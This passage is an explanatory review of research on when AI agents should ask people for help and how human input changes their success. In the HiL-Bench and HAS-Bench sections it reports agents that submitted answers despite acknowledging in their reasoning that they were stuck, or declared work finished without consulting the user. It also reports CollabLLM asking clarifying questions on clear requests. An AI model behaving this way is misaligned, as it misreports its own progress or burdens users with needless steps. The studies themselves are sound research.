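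For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a faulty opening request and a follow-up message that together meant the same as the original request. The researchers checked by hand that the message was necessary. They ran the agent on the faulty request to the end and counted its actions. Then they replayed the first 60 per cent of those actions, inserted the message, and let the agent continue. For comparison, they scored the run without the message against the user's final wishes.

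The success rates below, for the strongest and weakest of the six models on added requirements, follow from the study's counts of tasks.

| Change to the request | Claude Opus 4.5, no message | Claude Opus 4.5, with message | Mistral Large 3, no message | Mistral Large 3, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | 8% | 22% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 2% | 18% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 13% | 19% |

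The message mattered most when it corrected a mistake in the request, since an agent carrying out the wrong request can succeed only by luck. It mattered less when it withdrew a condition, because an agent can sometimes find the right answer even with the extra condition. When the agents adapted successfully, they usually did so within about ten actions of the message.

In the comparison runs the agent never receives the message, so the differences measure the value of the missing information. They don't measure how much worse the agent does when it learns that information late. Measuring that would require runs where the agent had the complete request from the start.

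One of the map tasks shows how an agent can take in a message and still get the answer wrong. The user wants to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. After the agent enters a starting point and requests directions, the user adds that the trip should start from Randyland, a local landmark. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the change, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the old route. In the successful run, it edits the form and has the site recalculate the route before answering. The agent has to find and redo everything that depended on the old information, including steps it has already taken on the website.

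A message occasionally did harm. On between 5 and 10 of the 165 retraction tasks, each model succeeded without the message but failed with it. Some of these reversals may be chance, because a model's runs can differ even when its instructions are the same. When Claude Haiku 4.5 failed an addition task both with and without the message, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in the run with the message.

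When the opening request had several faults, further messages usually helped. Opus 4.5's success rate was 5 per cent with no further messages, 21 per cent with one, 36 per cent with two and 42 per cent with three. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate rose with each of the first two messages, then fell from 21.2 to 20.6 per cent with the third, a difference of one task.

### Feedback in a stored memory

If the shelter's manager always wants costs first, she shouldn't have to say so for every report. A system can keep such preferences in a memory outside the model and add the relevant ones to the context when a new task starts. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) does this with the PRELUDE framework, which relies on the edits people already make to a draft before using it.

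Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. The user supplies a document to summarise, or notes for an email. The program searches its memory for the most similar earlier documents and retrieves the preferences it stored with them.
2. If it retrieves several, the language model merges them into one short description, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. The program adds this description to the agent's instructions, and the agent writes a draft.
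4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edits are substantial, the model writes a description of the preference that would best explain them, and the program stores it with a numerical representation of the document. If the user changed little or nothing, the program stores the description that the agent has just used.

The aim is to reduce the total amount of editing over $T$ documents,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y_t'),$$

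where $y_t$ is the agent's draft, $y_t'$ is the user's edited version, and $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 documents per task, with GPT-4 as both the agent and the simulated user. The user's preferences depended on where a document came from. For example, summaries of Wikipedia pages had to use bullet points, while summaries of film reviews had to be written as questions and answers. The agent was not told the source, so it had to recognise similar documents from their content.

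The best versions of CIPHER reduced the user's editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. The user still made some edits when an agent knew their true preferences from the start, so that agent's reduction is the most that learning could achieve. CIPHER achieved about 37 per cent of that reduction for summaries and 78 per cent for emails.

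A memory can also make the agent worse. The researchers tested two simpler methods that inferred one general preference from past edits and applied it to every document. For summaries, these increased editing by 20 and 35 per cent compared with no learning, although the larger figure varied widely between runs. A rule that the user wants bullet points does harm when the user wants the next summary written as a story for young children. The shelter's manager would have the same problem if the agent put costs first in a thank-you letter to volunteers.

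The tests with people were small. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73 per cent of the pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to one by an agent that had only seen examples of past edits. Three people edited summaries to fit preferences that the researchers gave them, and changed about twice as much in CIPHER's drafts as in those of the agent that was given the preference. Neither test followed people applying their own preferences over months of work, and real habits may be less consistent than a simulated user's fixed rules.

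A stored preference lasts across conversations until someone changes or deletes it. This is useful when the preference is right, but mistaken inferences and preferences the user has since dropped persist too. PRELUDE stores preferences as ordinary sentences, so the user can read and correct them. Unlike methods that train the model, it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, although the survey by Zou and colleagues lists it under supervised fine-tuning.

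### Feedback in the model's weights

Developers can also use feedback to train the model further, which changes its weights. They first collect many edits, answers or ratings from people who use the agent. In supervised fine-tuning, they turn these into examples of an input and the desired output. The shelter manager's notes might be the input, and her corrected report the output. In reinforcement learning, they turn the feedback into a reward signal, as in RLHF. After either kind of training, they test the new version and release it.

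The lesson then applies in every user's conversations with that version of the model and takes up no room in the context. According to Zou and colleagues' survey, fine-tuning produces more consistent behaviour than prompting, and reinforcement learning lets a model weigh immediate help against the user's later satisfaction.

The method is slow and expensive, however, and the model picks up the faults of its training data. If most of the edits come from people who write business reports, the model may learn habits that suit nobody else. With reinforcement learning, it is also hard to choose a reward that captures what people want, and training can be unstable. A mistaken lesson is harder to remove from a trained model than from a memory, where the sentence that records it can be deleted.

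Training works much better for lessons that apply to many people, such as how to respond when a user revises a request, than for one person's tastes. A developer could in principle train a separate version of the model for each user, but Gao and colleagues argue that this would be very expensive with millions of users and could make the model worse at other tasks. Training only a small set of added parameters per user would reduce the cost, but their concern about safety would remain, because developers test a model extensively before releasing it and those results may no longer hold after further training.

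## When should an agent turn to a person, and can it learn to?

An agent that never asks its user questions will sometimes do the wrong job. An answer can rescue the task, but the user has to stop to give it, and an agent that asks about everything saves them little work. An agent therefore needs a way to decide which questions are worth the interruption.

### Weighing a question against a guess

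The simplest rule compares two costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and $c$ the cost of the interruption. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

$$pL > c.$$

An agent preparing a sales report might have a 40 per cent chance of misreading which figures the manager wants. If a wrong reading leads to 30 minutes of rework, guessing wastes 12 minutes on average ($0.4 \times 30$). Asking takes 2 minutes of the manager's time, so it saves 10 minutes on average. The break-even chance of error is $p = c/L$, where $c$ is the time a question takes and $L$ is the time lost to a wrong guess. Here that is 2/30, or about 6.7 per cent, below which guessing takes less time on average than asking.

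That point depends on the stakes. If the chance of error is only 5 per cent, the expected loss on the report is 1.5 minutes and the agent should guess. If the chance of error is the same but the mistake would take five hours to undo, the expected loss is 15 minutes and the agent should ask. Any fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90 per cent sure" treats both cases the same, so it gets one of them wrong.

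Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a more general version of the rule to LLM agents. Call the agent's beliefs about what the user wants $b$, and let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best action given those beliefs. For a question $q$, the agent considers each possible answer $y$, works out its new beliefs $b_y$, and calculates

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b).$$

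The agent asks the question for which this value most exceeds the cost $c$, and acts if no question is worth its cost. In the sales example, $V(b)$ is a loss of 12 minutes and a full answer reduces that to zero, so the question is worth 12 minutes, as before. The general form also covers questions whose answers would not change what the agent does. If a flight has one seat left, asking about the traveller's seat preference is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is about it.

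Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities and predict the user's replies in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives, including confidence thresholds, for each task. The researchers also set the penalty for asking a question and the value of success, which a real user seldom states.

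### What goes into the price

Two minutes is only a proxy for how much a question burdens a person. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) penalizes an agent for each question and adds further penalties if the question is hard to read or the answer is unlikely to be useful. The burden also depends on timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments on office work in which people took time to recover from badly timed interruptions.

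How much harm a wrong guess does also depends on how easily the user can correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct the result. If the user can spot and fix a wrong draft in one minute, a question that takes two minutes is never worth asking. The paper reports that an agent making this comparison succeeded more often and asked fewer questions than agents prompted or trained to ask.

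Sometimes the agent can look for the answer instead. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent searching old records for a missing detail. If $r$ is the chance that the records contain the detail, and $\alpha$ is the chance that one search finds it if it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures is

$$q(k) = \frac{r\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-r+r(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

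If both chances are 50 per cent, the first search has a 25 per cent chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10 per cent chance. Each failure makes it more likely that the detail isn't there, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

Wang, Liu and Wang mainly study one person who supervises several agents. One coding agent might need to know which time zone defines a business day, while another needs to know whether a customer can combine two discounts. If the first agent asks a question it could have answered by searching, it delays the second. They prove that no rule that treats each agent separately is always best. They also show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works.

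Their own method takes tasks in pairs and estimates how much each delays the other. In 864 simulated cases, its costs were on average 0.07 per cent above the minimum and 18 to 31 per cent below those of three common rules. The model assumes that people always answer correctly and that the agent has good estimates of $r$ and $\alpha$.

### When the agent misjudges its own uncertainty

All these rules depend on the agent's estimate of its chance of error. In the sales report example, the true chance is 40 per cent. If the agent puts it at 5 per cent, it expects to lose 1.5 minutes by guessing, so it doesn't ask, and it loses 12 minutes on average to save the 2 minutes that asking would take. An agent can also be too cautious. If the true chance is 2 per cent and the agent puts it at 20 per cent, it asks, and takes 2 minutes of the manager's time to avoid an expected loss of 36 seconds.

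In this example, an overconfident agent that fails to ask a necessary question can waste up to 28 minutes, while a needless question wastes at most 2. Needless questions still add up if the agent asks them at every step.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves a related result for a model that can pass its work to a stronger model. How well the rule works depends on calibration, or how closely the model's estimated probabilities match actual outcomes. In the paper's simulations, the rule failed when calibration was poor.

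*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models notice when they need help. It contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five details removed or made unclear. One database task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied a detail if the question was about it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The benchmark includes only tasks that models almost never solved without asking.

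The table gives the results for the 150 database tasks. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Passed with all details given | Passed when it had to ask | Missing details it obtained | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
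| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

Even the best model passed only about a tenth of the programming tasks when it had to ask. The two GPT models rarely asked and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad. Claude often acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. It did this in 45 per cent of the failures that the researchers classed as task-alignment problems.

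The scoring lowers these pass rates, because an agent fails if it misses a single detail. An agent that obtains each of four details 61 per cent of the time, independently, gets all four in only 14 per cent of attempts. The models also date from early 2026 or before. But the share of details they obtained, which doesn't depend on this scoring, was low for the GPT models in particular.

An agent can't avoid the problem by asking all its questions at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude the database task without access to the database, the share of missing details it obtained fell from 61 to 11 per cent. Most gaps became visible only after it started working.

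### ReHAC: learning when to hand over a step

If a model's estimates of its own uncertainty are unreliable, developers can train it on the results of earlier decisions to involve a person. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method of this kind, ReHAC, in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*. At each step, a small model reads the record so far and chooses whether the agent or the person acts next. If it chooses the person, they exercise control by taking the step in the agent's place, for example by running a search or giving the final answer.

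Feng and colleagues trained the small model, a version of Llama 2, by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R(s,a) = T(s,a) - \lambda C(s,a).$$

Here $s$ is the record so far and $a$ is the action, which includes the choice of who takes the step. $T$ is the expected score on the task after that action, $C$ is the number of human steps from then on, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. The task score runs from 0 to 1, so with $\lambda = 0.08$ a human step is worthwhile only if it raises the expected score by more than 0.08. The penalty serves the same purpose as the two minutes in the sales example, but is measured in units of score.

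For the training data, 14 graduate students worked with a GPT-3.5 agent on 141 questions that required several searches of Wikipedia. At each step, a virtual coin toss decided whether the student or the agent acted. This produced about 2,000 records in which the work was divided in different ways, and the model could learn from them which handovers had been worthwhile.

In one case, the agent had to decide whether the Seven Days Battles or the Battle of Manila came first. It found the date of the Seven Days Battles, but it also found several battles of Manila, and when working alone it answered "unknown". ReHAC gave that step to the person, who saw that every date listed for Manila was later and chose the Seven Days Battles.

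With real people taking the human steps on 100 new questions, ReHAC earned a higher reward than random handovers or an agent that followed written instructions on when to hand over. It used about 30 per cent more human steps than the instructed agent when the penalty for each human step was 0.06, and about 20 per cent fewer when the penalty was 0.1. The researchers then repeated the comparison with GPT-4 in place of the person and a penalty of 0.08. In the results below, the score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

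| Who takes the steps | Human share of steps | Score | Score minus the price of human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Simulated person only | 100% | 54.8 | 23.9 |
| Chosen at random | 51% | 42.7 | 27.3 |
| Agent decides, following instructions | 34% | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| ReHAC | 51% | 46.9 | 31.4 |

The comparison with random handovers is the clearest, because the simulated person did about half the steps in both cases. Choosing which steps to hand over, instead of picking them at random, raised the score by 4.2 points.

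ReHAC's lead over the simulated person working alone depends on the penalty subtracted from the score for each human step. The person alone scored 7.9 points more before the penalty, using about 1.9 more human steps per question. With a penalty below about 0.04 (4 points) per step, leaving everything to the person would score higher than ReHAC. The penalty is also the same for every human step, whether it takes ten seconds or ten minutes.

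Feng and colleagues assumed that people perform better than the agent, which was reasonable with GPT-3.5. A developer who switched to a stronger agent would have to collect new records, because different handovers would be worth making. The students could also consult GPT-4's answers, so some of the benefit of the "human" steps may have come from a better model.

### Training models to ask better questions

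Most training for chat models rewards one reply at a time, so a clarifying question scores lower than a complete answer, even if the answer rests on a wrong assumption. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from HAS-Bench, instead rewards a reply based on how the rest of the conversation goes.

For each candidate reply, another model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The researchers then score the whole exchange by

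$$R^* = \text{task success} - \min(\beta \times \text{tokens}, 1) + \text{judged engagement},$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of text that the user must read or write, and a language model judges engagement. The average over several simulated futures is the reward for the reply. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asks about the user's requirements. A reward for immediate helpfulness favours the first reply, while the forward-looking reward favours the second.

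Wu, Galley and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. The trained versions did 18.5 per cent better on the tasks on average, but from a low base. The share of coding tests passed rose from 11 per cent to between 12 and 14 per cent, depending on the version.

A study of 201 people writing documents with an AI assistant gives better evidence of the effect on users. Those using CollabLLM finished 10.4 per cent faster than those using the original model, and 15.6 per cent faster than those using the model instructed to ask questions. The instruction alone therefore slowed people down, and one participant complained that the model kept repeating its questions.

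Training a model to ask for clarification can also make it ask too often. On a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o. But it also asked on 28 per cent of clear questions, compared with GPT-4o's 4 per cent. If one question in ten is ambiguous and each request for clarification takes two minutes, CollabLLM saves time over GPT-4o only when failing to clarify an ambiguous question wastes more than about 13 minutes.

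Trinh and colleagues trained a tool-using agent, Qwen3 32B, more directly. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a missing detail and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. A final reward depended on the share of missing details the agent had found. Under the per-question rewards alone, asking a question raises the agent's expected reward if the question has more than a 25 per cent chance of being relevant. The final reward lowers that threshold.

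After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and passed more of the 30 held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than which details database requests tend to omit. However, the simulated person had unlimited patience, and because every task was missing information, the model got no practice with requests that need no questions.

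### Magentic-UI: help built into the interface

A developer can give the user several points at which to contribute, rather than training a model to ask. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that takes this approach. A lead agent directs others that browse the web, write code and handle files. It treats the user as another team member and can assign them steps.

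The work goes through these stages:

1. The lead agent asks about anything unclear in the request and proposes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language.
2. The user edits the plan and accepts it. Nothing runs until then.
3. The agents carry out the plan while the user watches. The user can pause them, change the plan or take over the browser.
4. If the agents are stuck, the lead agent can ask the user for help. Its instructions tell it to try the other agents first.
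5. The agents request approval for actions that might be irreversible. Uploading a file always needs it and scrolling never does, while for a click a language model decides.
6. The user checks the answer and can ask for more work.

The instruction in the fourth step serves the same purpose as ReHAC's trained model. Mozannar and colleagues worked out the instruction's wording by trying out the system, because they had no data on when an interruption would have been right.

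They tested the arrangement on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and some calculation. GPT-4o ran the agents. One simulated user was o4-mini, a stronger model, and the other was GPT-4o with a human-written solution plan for each task.

| Arrangement | Tasks correct | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | – |
| User with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
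| User with a solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues present this as a large gain from light human involvement. But the user with the plan raised the number of correct tasks by about 35, while the agent asked for help in only about 16 tasks, so at least half of the gain must have come from something other than requests for help.

The two candidates are the simulated user's comments on the agent's plan before work began, and the final answers it supplied itself whenever the agents failed to give one, which happened in 18 per cent of tasks. The written plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers instructed the user not to reveal it, and found that it leaked in 6 per cent of the tasks that the agents answered. That figure excludes the tasks that the user answered. The 51.9 per cent therefore comes from working with a user who already knows how to solve the problem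 and often knows the answer.

The result for the stronger model doesn't have this flaw, but a stronger model could also replace the weaker one. The result is better evidence for asking a more capable source for help than for asking a person.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for an hour. Five wanted more clarifying questions when a request was vague, and two preferred several questions at once. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants generally wanted a say over payments. Three found it excessive to approve a plan change they had just requested. These preferences fit the cost rule, since people accepted interruptions when a mistake would be expensive and saw little need for them when the answer was obvious.

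### Kolab: forecasting what people will do with the work

If an agent could predict that a person would reject its work, it could ask a question before delivering it. In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make such predictions. They recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations for 115 hours as they did their own work with AI, mainly Claude, and labelled what the professionals did with an agent's output in 692 cases. The professionals adopted 65.9 per cent of these outputs unchanged, modified 19.1 per cent and rejected 15.0 per cent.

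Much of this happened outside the chat, where an agent normally can't see it. An architect asked for a floor plan, then rebuilt the walls in design software, keeping the zones but fixing the route through the lobby. A video producer found the sound of a generated clip unusable and had no credits left to try again.

In one test, the models received the recording up to the point where the agent delivered its output, and predicted whether the person would adopt, modify or reject it. An easier test also included what the person did next. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a label's cases that a model finds with how often the model is right when it uses that label. The first two columns average over the three labels, so a model gains little by always choosing the most common one.

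| Model | After seeing the response | Forecast | Forecast, rejections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "adopt" | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on only about half of the cases because of the cost, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others. All three models beat the simple baseline, but they were poor at predicting rejections, where a warning would be most useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted "adopt" for 71 per cent of the outputs that people later rejected. Showing the models more of the earlier work didn't reliably improve their predictions.

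Some rejections may be impossible to foresee from a recording, because they depend on a standard or a budget that the person hasn't mentioned. This limits how much forecasts can improve, but it doesn't justify a bias towards "adopt". An agent that knew only the overall rates would expect people to change or discard about a third of its outputs. If a two-minute question could prevent each such case, asking before every delivery would save time overall whenever the repair takes more than about six minutes. Better forecasts would let the agent ask only about the outputs most likely to need it.

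## Does an agent do better with human help than alone?

An answer or a correction from a person can help an agent complete a task it would have failed, but it can also make the agent fail a task it would have completed. Wu and colleagues measured the net effect in July 2026 by running five models on the 397 tasks of HAS-Bench, with and without a simulated user.

### The same tasks, with and without a person

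The tasks cover six domains. In the retail, telecom and airline tasks, an agent serves a customer and can change records in a database. The coding tasks involve producing software, the research tasks a research proposal, and the bargaining tasks an agreement between parties who want different things. Wu and colleagues started from 2,749 tasks in two existing benchmarks and removed near-duplicates and tasks they couldn't score reliably. They then gave each remaining task a reason to involve a person. For example, a customer might know something the agent can't look up, or a reviewer might have requirements that the first instruction leaves out.

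Each model attempted every task once alone (A1) and once in an "equal partnership" (A3). GPT-4.1 simulated the user and judged what a program couldn't check, such as whether a research proposal met its requirements.

With the user's help, the success rate rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, GPT-4.1-mini 13.7, Claude Sonnet 4 8.9 and DeepSeek-V3 2.5, while Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the five, lost 0.2. Scores that gave credit for partly completed tasks rose by 11.5 points on average. The table converts the published percentages into the number of tasks each model solved alone and with the user.

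| Domain (tasks) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (115) | 45 → 60 | 42 → 51 | 30 → 60 | 23 → 33 | 2 → 2 |
| Telecom (100) | 2 → 9 | 0 → 6 | 6 → 12 | 11 → 6 | 1 → 1 |
| Retail (94) | 32 → 40 | 10 → 37 | 31 → 42 | 24 → 37 | 1 → 0 |
| Airline (31) | 5 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 2 → 5 | 4 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Research (30) | 4 → 20 | 2 → 12 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 6 | 0 → 0 |
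| Bargaining (27) | 2 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 6 | 0 → 0 |

The averages give each domain the same weight, so GPT-4.1's large gain on 30 research tasks counts as much as its result on 115 coding tasks. If every task counts equally, GPT-4.1 gains 12.8 points instead of 16.9.

Agents solved fewer tasks with the user than alone in four of the 30 combinations of model and domain. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 each solved two fewer airline tasks, DeepSeek-V3 solved five fewer telecom tasks, and Llama failed the only retail task it had solved alone. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain most of these drops. Although GPT-4.1 completed fewer airline tasks with the user, it earned more partial credit on them (57 per cent, up from 46).

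Two of the models that gained nothing from human help in a domain failed for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a proposal for 87 per cent of the research tasks, but none of them passed. Its user contributed only 11 per cent of the steps, the lowest share for any model in any domain, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the agent declared its work finished without consulting its partner. In coding, Llama's user contributed 41 per cent of the steps, but Llama lacked the ability to use that help and produced work that could be scored for only 36 per cent of the tasks.

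### Rescues and breaks

The change in the success rate combines two effects. The rescue rate $r$ is the share of tasks the agent fails alone but solves with a person. The break rate $b$ is the share of tasks it solves alone but fails with a person. If the agent solves a share $s$ of tasks alone, then

$$\text{team success} = s + (1-s)\,r - s\,b.$$

The second term adds the rescued failures, and the third subtracts the broken successes.

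GPT-4.1 alone solved 45 of the 115 coding tasks and failed 70. With a user, it solved 60. Wu and colleagues report a rescue rate of 34.3 per cent, which means the team solved 24 of the 70 tasks that the agent had failed alone. The other 36 tasks the team solved were ones the agent had also solved alone, so the team failed 9 of those 45, a break rate of 20 per cent. Wu and colleagues don't publish break rates for this comparison, but the same calculation gives them for every model.

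| Model | Solved alone | Rescued | Broken | Solved with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 73 | 22 | 141 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56 | 80 | 26 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 | 69 | 19 | 119 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73 | 55 | 38 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Across all domains, GPT-4.1 working with the user solved about 24 per cent of the tasks it had failed alone (its rescue rate) and failed about 24 per cent of the tasks it had solved alone (its break rate). It still gained overall because it had failed 307 tasks alone and solved only 90. DeepSeek-V3 gained much less, mainly because it failed more than half of the tasks it had solved alone.

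Setting the gains equal to the losses shows when help stops being worthwhile. The team beats the agent alone only if $(1-s)\,r$ is greater than $s\,b$, which means that

$$s < \frac{r}{r+b}.$$

With GPT-4.1's overall rates, the limit is about 49 per cent. An agent that already solved more than half of such tasks would do worse with this kind of help if $r$ and $b$ stayed the same. Both might change, because a better agent may also be better at using good input and ignoring bad input.

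Some of these rescues and breaks probably had nothing to do with the user. Each model had one attempt per condition, and an agent that tries again alone will solve some tasks it failed before and fail some it solved. These changes cancel out on average, so they don't bias the net gain, but they inflate both the rescue rate and the break rate. Running the agents alone several times would show by how much.

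### More involvement, different users, fewer channels

To test whether more involvement helps, Wu and colleagues also compared the A3 runs with the A4 runs, which add one prepared message from the user. They limited this test to GPT-4.1 on the coding and research tasks, where the agent has the specification or research goal from the start and can make a serious attempt alone.

With the extra message, 27 tasks that had failed at A3 succeeded, and 13 that had succeeded failed. Almost all of the net gain was in coding, where 19 tasks changed to success and 6 to failure, raising the number of successes from 60 to 73. In research, 8 changed to success and 7 to failure. An LLM judge reviewed the 13 new failures and attributed 7 to a message that came too early and 6 to one that was redundant or distracting. It attributed none to misleading information so, if the judge was right, even accurate help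 can do harm when it is badly timed or unnecessary.

The user's manner mattered too. For each domain, the researchers wrote three personas with the same goal, private information and permissions. The coding personas were a novice who says little, a senior reviewer who gives detailed comments, and an impatient "speed hacker". GPT-4.1's success rate in coding differed by 21.8 points between the best and worst personas, more than the 13.0 points it gained from having a user at all. The gap was 33.4 points in research and less than 7 in each of the three customer-service domains. It reached 63.0 points in bargaining, but there a hostile negotiator makes agreement itself harder. The user's share of the steps differed by at most 4 points between personas in any domain, so differences in how much the users took part can't explain these gaps.

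Wu and colleagues reran GPT-4.1 with only one kind of input at a time to find out which kind helped. The table gives rescue rates for five of the benchmark's six "problem patterns", its categories of reasons for needing a person.

| Reason for needing a person | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user knows facts the agent can't observe | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
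| The user has unstated requirements | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Several people hold different parts of the answer | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| The work needs rounds of checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| The user changes the goal partway | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |

For the sixth pattern, actions that need authorisation, the researchers measured safety instead of rescues, and control alone did best. So all three channels together did best in only one of the six patterns. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra channels can add redundant exchanges, badly timed interruptions and coordination work.

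That result is weakened by the very small size of some task groups. The benchmark has only 18 tasks in which the goal changes, so the 11-point lead in the last row amounts to two tasks at most. The ranking also depends on the measure. With partial credit, all three channels together beat every single channel in four of the six patterns. Feedback alone beat all three channels together on both measures when several people held parts of the answer and when the work needed rounds of checking. Those two cases are the best evidence that more ways of taking part can make a team perform worse.

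### Tests with real people

No real person took part in any of these runs. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) recruited people to work with agents, although the agents used models from 2024. The person and the agent shared a workspace, such as a document or a data-analysis notebook, and either could edit it or send a message without waiting for a turn.

Ninety-nine people with relevant expertise or a practical need took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks. They planned trips, analysed tables of data, or wrote the "related work" section of a research paper, which reviews earlier studies. The agent ran on GPT-4o. At the end, each participant compared the joint result with one that an autonomous agent had produced from their first request.

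| Task | Preferred the joint result | 95% confidence interval | Satisfaction with the process (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 76–96% | 3.78 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62–86% | 4.06 |
| Related work | 66% | 53–79% | 3.06 |

People clearly preferred the joint results for the first two tasks, but the interval for the third comes close to an even split. However, the participants were judging work that they had helped to produce and would probably have recognised. Between 21 and 32 per cent of their actions were direct changes to the workspace, so some of the work was their own. The collaborative agent also learned more about what the person wanted as the session continued, while the autonomous agent had only the first request.

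The sessions were often difficult. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 per cent of them, such as an agent that gave no sign of what it was doing. In 40 per cent, the agent lost track of the situation. One agent kept running into the same programming error without asking for help or using the person's suggestion. Participants were least satisfied with related work, where they had firm views on how to organise the literature and often had to direct the agent step by step.

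Some of the friction may come from the interface. In a smaller test, professional travel planners and data analysts used two versions of the same agent, one in which either the person or the agent could act at any time and one in which they had to take turns. They preferred the first version in 70 per cent of comparisons. Results from agents that take strict turns, including most of those in the survey by Zou and colleagues, may therefore understate what a team can achieve.

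More recently, *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems working alone with the 29 teams in AgentDS, a data-science competition held over ten days in October 2025. The teams had 80 members in all and could use any AI tools. They worked on 17 prediction problems from six industries, such as detecting insurance fraud or estimating the shelf life of food. On each problem, a team's score was the share of entrants it matched or beat, or zero if it didn't enter.

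The researchers later tested AI systems with newer models on the same problems. Three coding agents running Claude Opus 4.7 would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th. GPT-5.5, which had to write each solution in a single attempt, would also have placed 11th. The best AI-only entry lost to eight teams and beat 21. Teams scored zero on every problem they skipped, and the median overall score was only 0.156 out of 1, so beating the average team did not require a high score.

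Luo and colleagues conclude that people working with AI outperform AI alone. The top of the ranking is consistent with that, but the comparison favoured the teams. The agents had ten minutes per problem, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions for each one. The researchers generated the data so that standard methods would do badly, for example by hiding an important variable in a set of images. They also compared a few AI systems with the best of 29 teams, and the best of many entries usually looks strong. However, the teams' AI tools were older than Claude Opus 4.7, which put the teams at a disadvantage.

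The teams' own reports give some idea of what people added. Several teams started with autonomous agents but switched to guiding the AI themselves. People worked out why a prediction model was failing, added features based on industry knowledge, and chose models they expected to work on new data. But Luo and colleagues didn't test any team's tools without the team, so AgentDS can't show how much the people contributed to a winning score.

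### How well do simulated users stand in for people?

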